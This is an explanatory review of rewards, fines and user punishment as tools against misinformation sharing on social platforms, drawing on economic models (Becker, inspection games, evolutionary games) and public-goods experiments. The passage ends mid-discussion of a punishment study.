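# Rewards and penalties against misinformation sharing on social platforms: mechanisms and evidence

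## What incentive schemes against misinformation try to change

An incentive scheme against misinformation is a set of rules that changes what people gain or lose by sharing true and false posts on a social platform. Some schemes penalize people who share falsehoods by fining them or showing their posts to fewer users. Others pay or publicly credit people for sharing accurate posts or correcting other people's false ones. Economists call any such set of rules a mechanism. It specifies who gains or loses what, for which action and on what evidence.

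Incentive schemes try to change what users gain or lose by sharing content. Most psychological research has tried other approaches. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, reviews four: correcting false claims, warning people about manipulation in advance, teaching media skills, and nudging users to think about accuracy. These mostly change what users know or notice.

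### Misinformation, disinformation and discernment

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who shares it. It is called disinformation when that person knows it is false. Van der Linden and colleagues prefer the broader term because intent is hard to prove without legal or historical documents. Any rule against deliberate lying faces the same difficulty.

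The "misleading" half of the definition is harder to apply. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but it implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, which nobody had evidence for at the time. The story became the most shared on Facebook that quarter. A fine for false statements would not cover the headline, and a fine for misleading ones would require a judge willing to rule on what a headline implies.

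Researchers commonly score people's behaviour by sharing discernment, which Nichols (2025), in *Truth warrants*, defines as the proportion of true content shared minus the proportion of false content shared. Someone who shares 40% of the true posts they see and 25% of the false ones has a discernment of 15 percentage points. Someone who shares everything or nothing scores zero.

### What a sharer gains and loses

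People share for attention, a sense of belonging, amusement and sometimes money. Evidence for belonging as a motive comes from *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025), which linked a survey of 1,308 American Twitter users to their posts. Users whose followers seemed one standard deviation more like-minded shared about 1.5 times as many links to real news sites on their own political side. This is a correlation, but in experiments the same researchers also found that a like-minded audience made people more willing to share.

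Many motives for sharing misinformation are harmless or even kind. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who might be expected to be careful, and found that 24% were willing to share possible misinformation. When asked why they shared claims they were unsure of, 38% said they wanted a second opinion, 37% found the claim interesting and 12% found it entertaining. In *Intervening and reducing sharing of false cancer treatments on social media*, 27% of participants who saw the posts without warning prompts agreed that the chance of giving hope to someone with cancer was a reason to share them.

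These gains come with a risk to reputation. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) explains honest speech through costly signalling theory, which comes from evolutionary biology. In this account, people mostly tell the truth because listeners catch a fair number of lies, remember who told them, gossip about it, and trust the liar less. Reposting weakens each of these steps. It takes one click and lets the reposter deny having endorsed anything. Marsili's example is Donald Trump, who answered "All it was is a retweet" when challenged for retweeting invented crime statistics.

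Being accurate does not always improve a person's reputation. *The cultural ecology of social media* treats accuracy as only one way of looking good, alongside being witty or loyal to a group, and cites a comparison of articles on the BBC's website in which the most-read kinds were not the most-shared. So a platform or government that wants to penalise falsehood has to do so itself, mainly by withholding access (to an account or an audience) or money.

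The person who shares misinformation gets the likes, but most of the harm falls on other people. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* points out that mere exposure to misinformation can increase later belief in it, and that because platforms are networked, one person's decision to share can reach and influence many others.

The same imbalance explains why people check so little. Accurate information resembles what economists call a public good, such as street lighting, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to reserve for those who paid. The resemblance is imperfect, since a newspaper can put careful reporting behind a paywall and a reliable poster may earn some standing. Suppose checking a claim takes ten minutes, which a user values at $2, and each of 200 followers would gain 5 cents from not being misled. The check is worth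 $10 to the followers, but the user gets almost none of that benefit and so skips it. An incentive scheme tries to give the checker more of the $10 or make the careless sharer bear some of the followers' loss.

### Four kinds of sharer

How well an incentive scheme works depends on why a person shares falsehoods. It helps to distinguish four types of sharer, although the same person can be a different type at different times.

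The inattentive sharer would rather not spread falsehoods but does not stop to think. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false. People asked to judge accuracy rated true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. People asked whether they would share the headlines chose true ones 5.9 points more often. Among Republicans, 15.7% thought a false headline about police arresting hundreds of migrants with suicide vests was accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

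Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, set out the theory behind this as a formula for the satisfaction U that a person expects from sharing a post:

U = −a₁·β_F·F + a₂·β₂·C₂ + … + a_k·β_k·C_k

F is how false the post is, and β_F is how much the person dislikes sharing falsehoods. Each C is some other quality, such as being funny or flattering to the person's party, and its β is how much the person cares about it. Each a is 1 if the quality crosses the person's mind at that moment and 0 if not, and only a few can be 1 at once. A user who cares a great deal about truth (a large β_F) can therefore still share a falsehood if its falsity doesn't cross their mind (a₁ = 0). For the same reason, a fine for false posts cannot deter someone who never asks whether the post is false. Announcing the fine may help more by reminding this user to consider accuracy than by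 threatening a penalty.

Habitual sharers share posts because they are used to doing so. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) provides the main evidence. Participants decided whether to share 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, and the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40% of the false headlines shared. In 2025 Clearer Thinking's *Report #12*, part of a project that re-examines psychology papers, found that the first three of the four studies had no quality checks on participants. People who click at random would tend to look both habitual and undiscerning, so they could have produced part of the link. The report also rejected the paper's claim that thinking about accuracy does not deter habitual sharers, because the data gave no sign that accuracy ratings helped them less than anyone else. Ceylan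 and colleagues dispute most of the criticism and say that later studies with quality checks gave comparable results. Habitual sharers probably exist, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much misinformation they account for. If habit is the cause, feedback after every share should do more than a rule announced once, which should do little. The same team based an experiment on this idea, using rewards to train habits.

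People who share a false post because they believe it expect no penalty, and they expect to gain if the scheme rewards accuracy. They can learn from a fine only after they receive it, and only if they accept the verdict. If they reject the verdict, they will believe they were fined for being honest.

Spread seekers want reach above all and have little reputation or identity to lose. They will post whatever spreads furthest. Warning labels and accuracy reminders give them no reason to stop, but losing audience or income might.

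Pennycook and colleagues estimated how much different causes contribute to the sharing of false headlines. In an experiment with 710 Americans, they compared ordinary sharing decisions with decisions made straight after judging each headline's accuracy. They attributed 51% of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, 33% to honest confusion about accuracy and 16% to people preferring something else over accuracy. The 16% covers ordinary partisans as well as spread seekers. All three estimates describe people who answer online surveys.

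Misinformation sharing on real platforms is extremely concentrated. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered American voters during the 2020 election. Only 2,107 of them, 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites, and they supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Their motives are unknown. At most 7% were automated accounts. Their average age was 58, and three quarters of their posts were retweets, which would fit sincere believers or habitual sharers as well as spread seekers. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their surveys include such people.

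### The four parts of a scheme

Anyone designing an incentive scheme must decide which act to reward or punish, how to detect it, who judges what is true, and what the reward or punishment will be.

*Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (Globig, Holtz and colleagues, 2023) tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons on a mock platform. The act is sharing a post. Detection is automatic because other users see every shared post. Those users are also the judges, and the consequence is a number on the screen. Under a law that fines people for false statements, the act is much the same, but detection depends on somebody noticing and complaining, so the detection rate (the probability that a false post is found and penalised) may be low. The judge is a court, and the consequence is money. Because detection, judge and consequence all differ, a legislator can learn very little about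 the effect of a fine from evidence that the buttons work.

Weibo targets a different act by paying users to write corrections under other people's posts. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) examines this scheme and cites earlier findings that difficult claims take volunteers more work and get less of their attention. Unless pay rises with difficulty, paying users will probably bring in mostly easy corrections.

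Strategic users learn the rules and do whatever benefits them most, so they will look for the weakest of the four parts. For example, they will repost if only original posts count, and recruit friends to vote if other users are the judges.

### What it would mean to deter

A useful deterrent reduces false shares without an equal loss of true ones. Scaring everyone into silence would stop misinformation, but it would stop true posts too. The person in the earlier example shares 40% of true posts and 25% of false ones. If a fine moves these figures to 38% and 15%, discernment rises from 15 points to 23. If it moves them to 25% and 10%, the person shares less but discernment is still 15 points.

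Percentages also don't show how rare false posts are. Experiments usually show true and false headlines in equal numbers, whereas the Twitter users in Marie and Petersen's study shared 43 links to real news sites for every link to a false one. In a hypothetical feed of 10,000 posts, 200 of them false, cutting both sharing rates by 15 percentage points, as in the second case above, would prevent 30 false shares and 1,470 true ones. Even a small false-positive rate, the probability that a scheme wrongly penalises a true post, can therefore cause a lot of harm.

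Multiples also need care, because they can make a small change look large. When Pennycook and colleagues had people rate one headline's accuracy before the sharing task, discernment, the gap between true and false sharing, was 2.0 times as large in one experiment and 2.4 times as large in another. False sharing fell and true sharing didn't change, which is the right pattern. But doubling a gap as small as the 5.9 points in their first study adds only about six points.

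### Kinds of evidence

Much of the research measures intentions by asking people in a survey whether they would share a headline. This is cheap and allows random assignment, but no follower sees the post and a careless answer has no consequences. Answering one question can also change the answer to another. *Good news or bad news?*, a study of high school students, left out all questions about truth because judging whether a claim is true can change what people then say they would share.

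Laboratory experiments that attach real money to participants' choices can show whether people respond to a payoff. But they do so under unusually favourable conditions, because the experimenter already knows which posts are true and can pay or penalise every choice without error, which no platform can do.

A simulated feed adds the look of a platform and some social feedback, which may be partly staged. In their sharing experiment, Globig and colleagues told participants that others were reacting to their posts in real time, but the reactions came from an earlier group. Using staged reactions keeps conditions equal for everyone, but researchers then cannot observe how users answer one another, form camps or vote tactically. They can explore such behaviour with mathematical models, though the results are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about users.

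Platform data record what people did when they had friends, enemies and an audience to consider. These data are usually observational, which leaves causes uncertain, but researchers occasionally run a true experiment on a platform. Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages on randomly assigned dates to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, asking them to rate one headline. Over the following 24 hours, the quality of the news sites these users linked to rose.

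Both sorts of platform study also tend to misclassify some articles, because researchers cannot check millions of posts and rate the websites instead. An accurate article on a disreputable site counts as fake, and the *Tribune* headline counts as sound. The choice of which list of false news sites to use can reverse a result. In one of Marie and Petersen's analyses, users with more like-minded followers shared 1.7 times as many links to false news sites on their own side when one published list was used to identify the sites, and about half as many when another was used, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance.

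## When a fine deters: detection, size of penalty and wrongly punished posts

A fine deters a false post if the sharer expects to lose more by sharing it than they gain. Suppose a user believes a post is true with probability q and gains b from sharing it. The platform charges a fine F, its detection rate is d and its false-positive rate is e. If the post is false, which has probability 1 − q, the user expects to pay dF. If it is true, the user expects to pay eF. A user who cares only about the average payoff therefore shares if

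b > (1 − q)dF + qeF

Suppose a user gains 1 from sharing a post (b), the fine is 10 (F), and the platform fines 30% of false posts (d) and 2% of true ones (e). The expected fine is then 3 for a post the user knows to be false and 0.2 for one they know to be true. The gain equals the expected fine when the user's probability that the post is true (q) is 2/2.8, or about 0.71, so the user shares only posts they are more than 71% sure are true.

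This fine stops many true posts. A user who judges evidence well withholds every post they consider 60% likely to be true, and six in ten of those posts are true. Someone who is 90% sure that a false post is true expects to lose only 0.48, so they share it. Deterring that person would take a fine of about 21.

If the false-positive rate (e) rises to 0.1, the expected fine on a known truth is 1, which equals the benefit of sharing (b), so users no longer gain by sharing even posts they are certain are true. In general, the fine has to exceed b/d, where d is the detection rate, to deter known falsehoods, and stay below b/e to keep known truths worth sharing. That allows fines between 3.3 and 50 when e is 0.02, but the upper limit falls to 10 when e is 0.1.

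The range of workable fines can disappear when users gain different amounts from posting. If a spread seeker gains 20 from a post and an ordinary user gains 1, the fine must be above 67 to deter the spread seeker's false posts and below 50 to avoid deterring the ordinary user's true posts. No flat fine can do both, but one that grows with a post's audience might, because the fine would rise with the gain.

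In the earlier hypothetical feed of 10,000 posts, 200 of them false, a detection rate of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 would lead to 60 fines for false posts and 196 for true ones. Users who notice that about three quarters of the fines are for true posts have little reason to accept a ruling against their own.

### Certain punishment and severe punishment

The sharing rule extends Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, in which a criminal weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. When a user knows a post is false, the rule reduces to Becker's comparison, and the user shares the post if b > dF.

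Only the product of the detection probability d and the fine F matters here, so a platform could check a tenth as many posts, fine ten times as much, and deter equally well. Because checking posts costs money and announcing a bigger fine costs almost nothing, Becker's best deterrent, as Spengler summarises it, is the maximum penalty with minimum detection.

For misinformation, this works only if the false-positive rate falls too. A platform that checks a tenth as many posts, just as carefully, cuts d to 0.03 and e to 0.002. With a fine of 100, the threshold stays at 71%, although one true post in 500 now draws a fine 100 times what its author gained from it. But if the platform saves effort by checking carelessly, so that e stays at 0.02, the expected fine on a post its author knows is true is 2, twice what the post brings in, so nobody shares anything.

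Evidence from ordinary crime supports the certainty of getting caught as a deterrent more than the severity of punishment. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) notes that some field studies find less crime with harsher punishment, while others find no effect. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) cites research in which certainty is often the more reliable deterrent.

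Their own experiment suggests one reason why harsher penalties deter less than expected. They put 675 people into groups of three, in which one member could take about €9 meant for the Red Cross. That person knew the sanction for getting caught but not the probability of detection, which another member, the enforcer, had set between 25% and 85%. When a participant rather than a computer had chosen the sanction, enforcers paid for more detection at higher sanctions. The potential takers did not anticipate this, and their average guess about detection was nearly the same at every sanction, even though they earned money for guessing correctly. The experiment concerned taking money from a charity, but a platform's checking is also mostly invisible to its users. A platform that raises fines and checks more posts should probably publicise the extra checking too.

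### The cost of a new account

A platform's penalties apply only to the account. A user facing a penalty F that exceeds R, the cost of replacing the account, can abandon it and open a new one. The effective penalty is therefore the smaller of F and R.

Margolin and Wang (2025) point out in *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media* that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X asked new users for little more than an email address or phone number, and that people can buy accounts that already have followers. If R is 2 in the example above, the expected loss from sharing a known falsehood is at most 0.6, less than the gain of 1. The platform can't change that by announcing a larger penalty. It would have to catch more than half of all false posts to make the expected loss exceed the gain.

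Platform penalties weigh most on people with a reputation to protect, such as someone who has spent ten years gathering followers, and least on owners of throwaway accounts, who have almost nothing to lose. They might affect some of the supersharers in the 2020 election study, who presumably valued their accounts.

A platform can raise R by making newcomers earn something that it can later withdraw, as YouTube did when it raised the threshold for joining the programme that pays creators. A penalty larger than R has to reach the person behind the account, either through the courts or through the legal liability that Margolin and Wang want users to accept before a post can spread widely.

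### Propagation hunting

Spread seekers rarely know which post will go viral. Because posting takes almost no money or effort, they do best to post many variants and see which one spreads. Margolin and Wang call this propagation hunting. They cite a *Wired* report on a town where people registered more than 100 pro-Trump websites during the 2016 campaign and bought Facebook profiles by the hundred to push their stories. They also cite accounts that post enormous amounts of false news, but this is weaker evidence because an account can post a lot without testing variants.

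A made-up example shows how the cost of writing can deter people more than a platform's penalty does. Suppose each variant has a one in 1,000 chance of going viral and a viral post earns $500, so a variant is worth 50 cents on average. The platform catches 1% of variants and bans the account behind each one, which costs $2 to replace. That adds an expected cost of 2 cents per variant. If a person needs $1 worth of time to write each variant, posting them loses money. If an AI system writes each one for 1 cent, the spread seeker earns an average of 47 cents per variant and has reason to produce thousands. To deter a spread seeker who uses AI, the platform would have to catch about a quarter of the variants or make an account cost about $50 to replace.

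Posts that are easy to produce also lower the detection rate, because there are more of them to check. If fact-checkers can examine 1,000 posts a day, they cover 10% of 10,000 suspicious posts but only 1% of 100,000. Waiting to see which posts spread does not solve the problem, since a check can take days and a later correction does not fully undo the effect of a false claim.

Automated filters are faster, but Margolin and Wang argue that spread seekers can learn a predictable filter and write around it, while a secret filter leads them to send even more variants to find out what gets through. This is a good reason to doubt that filters are enough, but AI can also make checking easier. The growth of propagation hunting will depend partly on whether examining a post gets easier as fast as writing one does.

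### When the platform chooses how much to check

The sharing rule assumes a fixed detection rate, but the platform decides how much to check, and it has less reason to check when there is little to find. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as if it were part of nature.

The alternative is the inspection game, in which the user chooses whether to post a falsehood and the platform chooses whether to check. The user gains b from posting a falsehood and loses F if the platform checks it. The platform loses c by checking and gains h if it catches a falsehood. Each cell of the table gives the user's payoff and then the platform's.

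| | Platform checks | Platform does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **User posts a falsehood** | b − F, h − c | b, 0 |
| **User does not** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

If F is larger than b and h is larger than c, constant checking would stop all false posts. The platform would then have no reason to check, and once it stopped, the user would gain from posting falsehoods again. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the platform checks a share x of posts, the user gains b − xF on average from posting a falsehood, which is zero when x = b/F. If the user posts falsehoods a share y of the time, the platform gains yh − c on average from a check, which is zero when y = c/h.

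With b = 1, F = 10, c = 2 and h = 8, the platform checks 10% of posts and 25% of posts are false. Doubling the fine to 20 cuts checking to 5% and leaves falsehoods at 25%. This is Tsebelis's result that a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce a rule but not how often people break it.

In this model, falsehoods become rarer only if checking gets cheaper or catching them becomes more valuable to the platform. Halving c to 1 would reduce them to 12.5%. If false posts attract so much engagement that h is below c, the platform never checks, so the size of the fine makes no difference. This is an argument for rules that penalise platforms as well as users.

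Hiring others to check can create a similar problem. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders its agent catches. Heavier expected punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it reduces how closely the authority can get the agent to monitor. A platform that pays outside fact-checkers for each offender they catch might have the same problem.

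Tsebelis's result depends on the platform being able to adjust its checking at any time. If a law fixes the checking rate, or the platform can credibly commit to one, users face a known risk and Becker's reasoning applies again. With a fine of 10, checking slightly more than 10% of posts makes the expected fine for any falsehood exceed the gain from sharing it, and with a larger fine the platform can check less. It is hard, however, for the platform to keep checking once it stops finding falsehoods.

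The result also fails if the platform cannot check enough posts. With a fine of 10, it would need to check 10% of posts, so if it can check only 5%, every user in the model posts falsehoods. With a fine above 20, checking 5% is enough, and falsehoods fall to 25%. Given how many posts there are, this version with limited checking may describe human fact-checkers better than the standard game does.

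The game is also played only once. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated in *Crime and Punishment* whether a one-off game between two players can represent law enforcement, and Bianco argued for a repeated game. Repetition would let a platform build a reputation for checking, which could serve as the commitment that the one-off game lacks.

Real people may not reason as the theory assumes. Rauhut and Junker had 196 participants in Leipzig play a version of the game with real money for 30 rounds. Some could steal from each other, gaining 5 points per theft, and others could pay to inspect them. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The theory predicted that the heavier punishment would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The punishment affected theft more strongly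 than it affected inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't strategize perfectly.

The enforcers in Friehe and colleagues' experiment departed even further from the theory by choosing more detection when the sanction was higher. But they were spending their own money to protect a donation, so they resemble volunteer fact-checkers more than a company watching its costs. Together, the two experiments suggest that a larger fine would probably deter some false posts, and that a profit-seeking platform would respond partly by checking less.

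### Leaving the checking to someone else

Users could verify posts themselves, but each can hope somebody else will do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and *Incentivizing the Dissemination of Truth Versus Fake News in Social Networks* (Ehsanfar and Mansouri, 2018) applies it to news. In its model, verifying reduces a user's payoff by 0.5, and everyone loses 0.9 if too few people verify.

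The logic is easiest to see when one verifier is enough. Let N be the number of users and p the probability that each one verifies. A user has no preference either way when the cost of verifying equals the loss multiplied by the chance that nobody else verifies:

0.5 = 0.9 × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

A larger audience makes a post more likely to go unchecked. With two users, each verifies 44% of the time and the chance that nobody does is 31%. With 100 users, each verifies 0.6% of the time and the chance that nobody does rises to 55%.

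Ehsanfar and Mansouri's full version has 100 ordinary users and needs between five and eight verifiers to match the number of active fake-news publishers. The verifiers share a reward funded by all users. Nobody verifies if the total reward is below 4, and about 9% do if it is 5. That is close to simple division, since 5 covers the costs of ten people at 0.5 each. Verification also dies out, despite the reward, if too few people verify at the start. The payoffs are invented, so the 9% has no meaning outside the model, but any fixed pool of money can support only as many verifiers as it can pay.

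A fine can give users a reason of their own to check posts before sharing them. In this section's first example, a user who is 60% sure that a post is true withholds it because of the fine. Checking first and sharing the post only if it proves true would be worth 0.48 to the user on average, after allowing for wrongful fines. The user will therefore check if the effort of doing so, measured on the same scale, is less than 0.48. Without a fine, the user would share the post unchecked.

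### Models with governments, platforms and users

Many recent papers add a government to the game. They mostly use evolutionary models, in which people gradually switch to strategies that earn more than average. Researchers choose the payoffs for each group and calculate where behaviour settles.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, model a government, firms that generate content with AI, and users. When the government regulates and users adopt the content, firms become honest if

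reward + penalty + reputation loss + market return > cost of accuracy

In one simulation, firms' incentives for accuracy, including the penalty, total 8, while accuracy costs 20. The government ends up regulating all the time, firms produce only false content, and users adopt it anyway. In another, the incentives other than the penalty total 13 against the same cost, so firms turn honest once the penalty exceeds 7. A moderate penalty therefore has a lasting effect only if it raises the total above the cost of accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can curb misinformation, but their inequality does not support so general a claim. Its terms are added together, so a large enough penalty could satisfy it without market incentives.

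Penalties matter less in *Evolutionary Game Analysis of AI-Generated Disinformation Governance on UGC Platforms* (2026), which covers platforms for user-generated content. In its simulations, government penalties of 2, 4 and 6 on passive platforms all led to active platforms, participating users and strict supervision, and larger penalties only sped this up. But the researchers chose many of the other payoffs to meet the conditions for that outcome, so the simulations are poor evidence that it would occur in practice.

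*Evolutionary dynamics of a four-stakeholder ecosystem for misinformation governance on short-video platforms* (Song and Song, 2026) adds online media as a fourth group. In the model, platforms end up moderating actively and users assess claims carefully, while the government supervises loosely and the media still publish without verifying. Strict supervision again changes how quickly the groups reach this outcome, but not the outcome itself.

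In some models, penalties that adjust to behaviour work better than fixed ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Game Analysis and Strategy Optimization for Short-Video Platform Regulation*, found that fixed penalties and subsidies could leave governments and platforms oscillating, much as in the inspection game. They recommend a dynamic penalty to stabilise the system. *Evolutionary Game Research on Supervision Strategy of Short Video Platform* compares fixed penalties with graded ones, and in that model platforms facing graded penalties always choose strict supervision. This is plausible because the penalty rises with the number of violations, but a real regulator would first have to detect and measure them.

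All of these results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. Song and Song call theirs "illustrative rather than empirically calibrated". They varied every value by up to 30% and got the same outcome in 197 of 200 trials, but changes of that size could not have altered the media's behaviour. In their model, publishing a verified report costs 22 and an unverified one costs 10. Even if the first cost fell by 30% and the second rose by 30%, verifying would still cost more (15.4 against 13), and the media earn the same revenue either way at the reported outcome.

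Li and colleagues also assume that a regulating government penalises every false item and never an accurate one. In the sharing rule, this sets the detection rate to 1 and the false-positive rate to 0, which leaves out the main difficulties of fining people for misinformation. Platforms could supply some of the missing numbers, such as the cost of a check and how often appeals overturn penalties.

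## Punishment between users: cooperation experiments and sharing networks

Users can also punish one another by mocking a false post, correcting it in a public reply or unfollowing whoever shared it, and the platform doesn't pay them for this. But replying takes effort and may start a quarrel, so users are tempted to leave it to others, as they are with checking. Economists study this kind of problem with the public-goods game, a laboratory experiment in which contributing money helps the group but keeping it earns the individual more.

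### The public-goods game

Four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can exchange for real money at the end. They decide simultaneously how many to put into a joint project, and they keep the rest. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who contributed nothing. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to its contributor.

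If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If they all keep their tokens, each earns 20. If one player free rides by keeping all 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, the free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each. Keeping all 20 tokens earns a player 12 more than contributing them, whatever the others do.

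On a social platform, the contribution might be ten minutes spent checking a claim, or the likes a user gives up by not posting a doubtful one. In the laboratory, contributions tend to start fairly high and then fall sharply. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which players at first gave 40 to 60% of their tokens on average, but 73% of them gave nothing in the final round.

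### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the game. After seeing each other's contributions, players could assign punishment points to one another. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first two points against a player cost the punisher 1 token each and later ones cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points. If all players care only about money, and know this about each other, nobody pays to punish, so players have no punishment to fear and nobody contributes.

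The 112 students who took part contributed more when they could punish each other. Some stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. They contributed 17.0 tokens on average with punishment and 7.5 without. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of them contributed everything, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. The experimenters reshuffled the other students' groups every round, so punishers would almost never benefit if their targets behaved better later. These students still contributed 11.5 tokens on average with punishment and 3.7 without.

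Players punished most heavily those who contributed furthest below the average. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two thirds of the round's earnings. Much of the effect came from the threat alone, since contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment, before anyone had used it.

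The lone free rider earns 44 tokens. If the other three players each assign one punishment point, that falls to 30.8, less than the 32 the free rider would have earned by contributing. The group loses 16.2 tokens: 13.2 from the free rider and 3 that the punishers spent. If the free rider then contributes fully, the group earns 12 more tokens per round than before and recovers the loss within two rounds. It recovers nothing if the players never meet again, as is the case in many quarrels on social media.

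Fehr and Gächter's real experiment followed a similar course. Sefton, Shupp and Walker point out in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* that its fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it in the first round, but about 20% more by the last round.

### Punishing contributors, and revenge

Punishment helped in that experiment because players mostly aimed it at free riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. In every city people punished those who gave less than they did, but in some they also spent heavily on punishing players who had given as much as they had or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and it was uncommon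 where most of the earlier experiments had been run.

In Melbourne, average contributions were 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it. In Athens, they were 6.4 and 5.7. Punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was heavier, and the correlation was very strong (rank correlation −0.90).

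Revenge is a likely motive. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors, and players who had just lost tokens to punishment punished more antisocially in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker, but correlations across 16 groups of students cannot establish a cause. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest resentment of do-gooders, suspicion of unusual generosity and a wish to punish anyone who behaves differently. Some of the punishment may have been meant to encourage larger contributions, because the category includes fining someone who gave equally little.

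Players in both of these experiments could not take revenge on a particular punisher. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let them do so. Punished players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. This made contributors less willing to punish free riders, so cooperation broke down and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), the working paper that preceded the article, reports on three sessions in which groups changed every round. Contributions averaged about 5.0 tokens when players could punish and retaliate, and 3.6 when they could do neither. (The paper prints 3.8 for the first average, which does not match its session figures.) In a separate session with punishment but no retaliation, contributions averaged 10.4 tokens, against 6.9 without punishment. The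 two increases are fairly similar in proportion. The difference was clearer in the last round, when players gave an average of 3.1 tokens if punishment could be met with retaliation and 9.3 if it could not.

Public replies on a social platform resemble the version of the experiment that allows retaliation, because the target can see who wrote the reply, answer it, and bring in friends who were not part of the original exchange. This gives users who notice a false post another reason to ignore it.

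### Rewards between players

Sefton and colleagues compared punishments with rewards directly. Groups of four played ten ordinary rounds, then ten in which each player received six extra tokens after the contribution stage. Depending on the group, players could use each token to take 10 cents from another member, to give another member 10 cents, or to do either. Each token used cost its owner 10 cents.

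At first both rewards and punishments raised contributions. Over the ten rounds players stopped giving rewards, and contributions fell below those of groups that had no such option. Punishment kept contributions up, although it reduced total earnings in the early rounds. The groups that could use both contributed and earned the most. Sefton and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference between rewards and punishments is that players must pay for a promised reward every time it succeeds, but don't have to carry out a threat that works.

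Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Rewards sustained contributions as well as punishment did, and groups with rewards earned more. When players had both options, punishing did not raise contributions and lowered earnings. An important difference is that Sefton and colleagues hid players' identities and changed their order on the screen each round, so nobody could build a reputation or return a favour. Players in Rand and colleagues' experiment kept the same identity throughout, so generous players could expect others to remember their generosity.

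Most social media accounts also keep the same identity over time, so the result with lasting identities is the better guide to exchanges between people who know each other. But players in both experiments knew exactly who had contributed. On social media, a like is free, and the person giving it may be rewarding a joke or a partisan insult.

### Fines as prices

A penalty can also change what people think an act means. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but now saw the extra time as something they could buy.

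The sharing rule in the previous section has no term for guilt, but one can easily be added. Suppose a user would gain 1 from a post they know to be false, but would feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 1.5. They don't post it. If an expected fine of 0.5 removes the guilt, they would lose only 0.5 by posting, so they post it. The expected fine would have to exceed 1 to deter them.

A sample of ten centres in one city is too small to show how often small fines backfire. In most of the public-goods experiments, contributions rose when players could deduct money from each other, and these deductions also expressed the disapproval of the players who had been let down. An automatic charge from a platform might convey less disapproval.

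### When punishment leaves a group better off

Results differ between punishment experiments partly because each experiment fixes dozens of details, such as the number of rounds or whether players can talk. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 of these details at once. Its 7,100 participants, recruited online, made 147,618 decisions under 360 sets of conditions. Groups of 2 to 20 people played 1 to 30 rounds. The sets of conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

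Alsobay and colleagues first ran 320 experimental conditions once each to look for patterns, then ran 40 new conditions 8 to 12 times each to see whether the patterns held.

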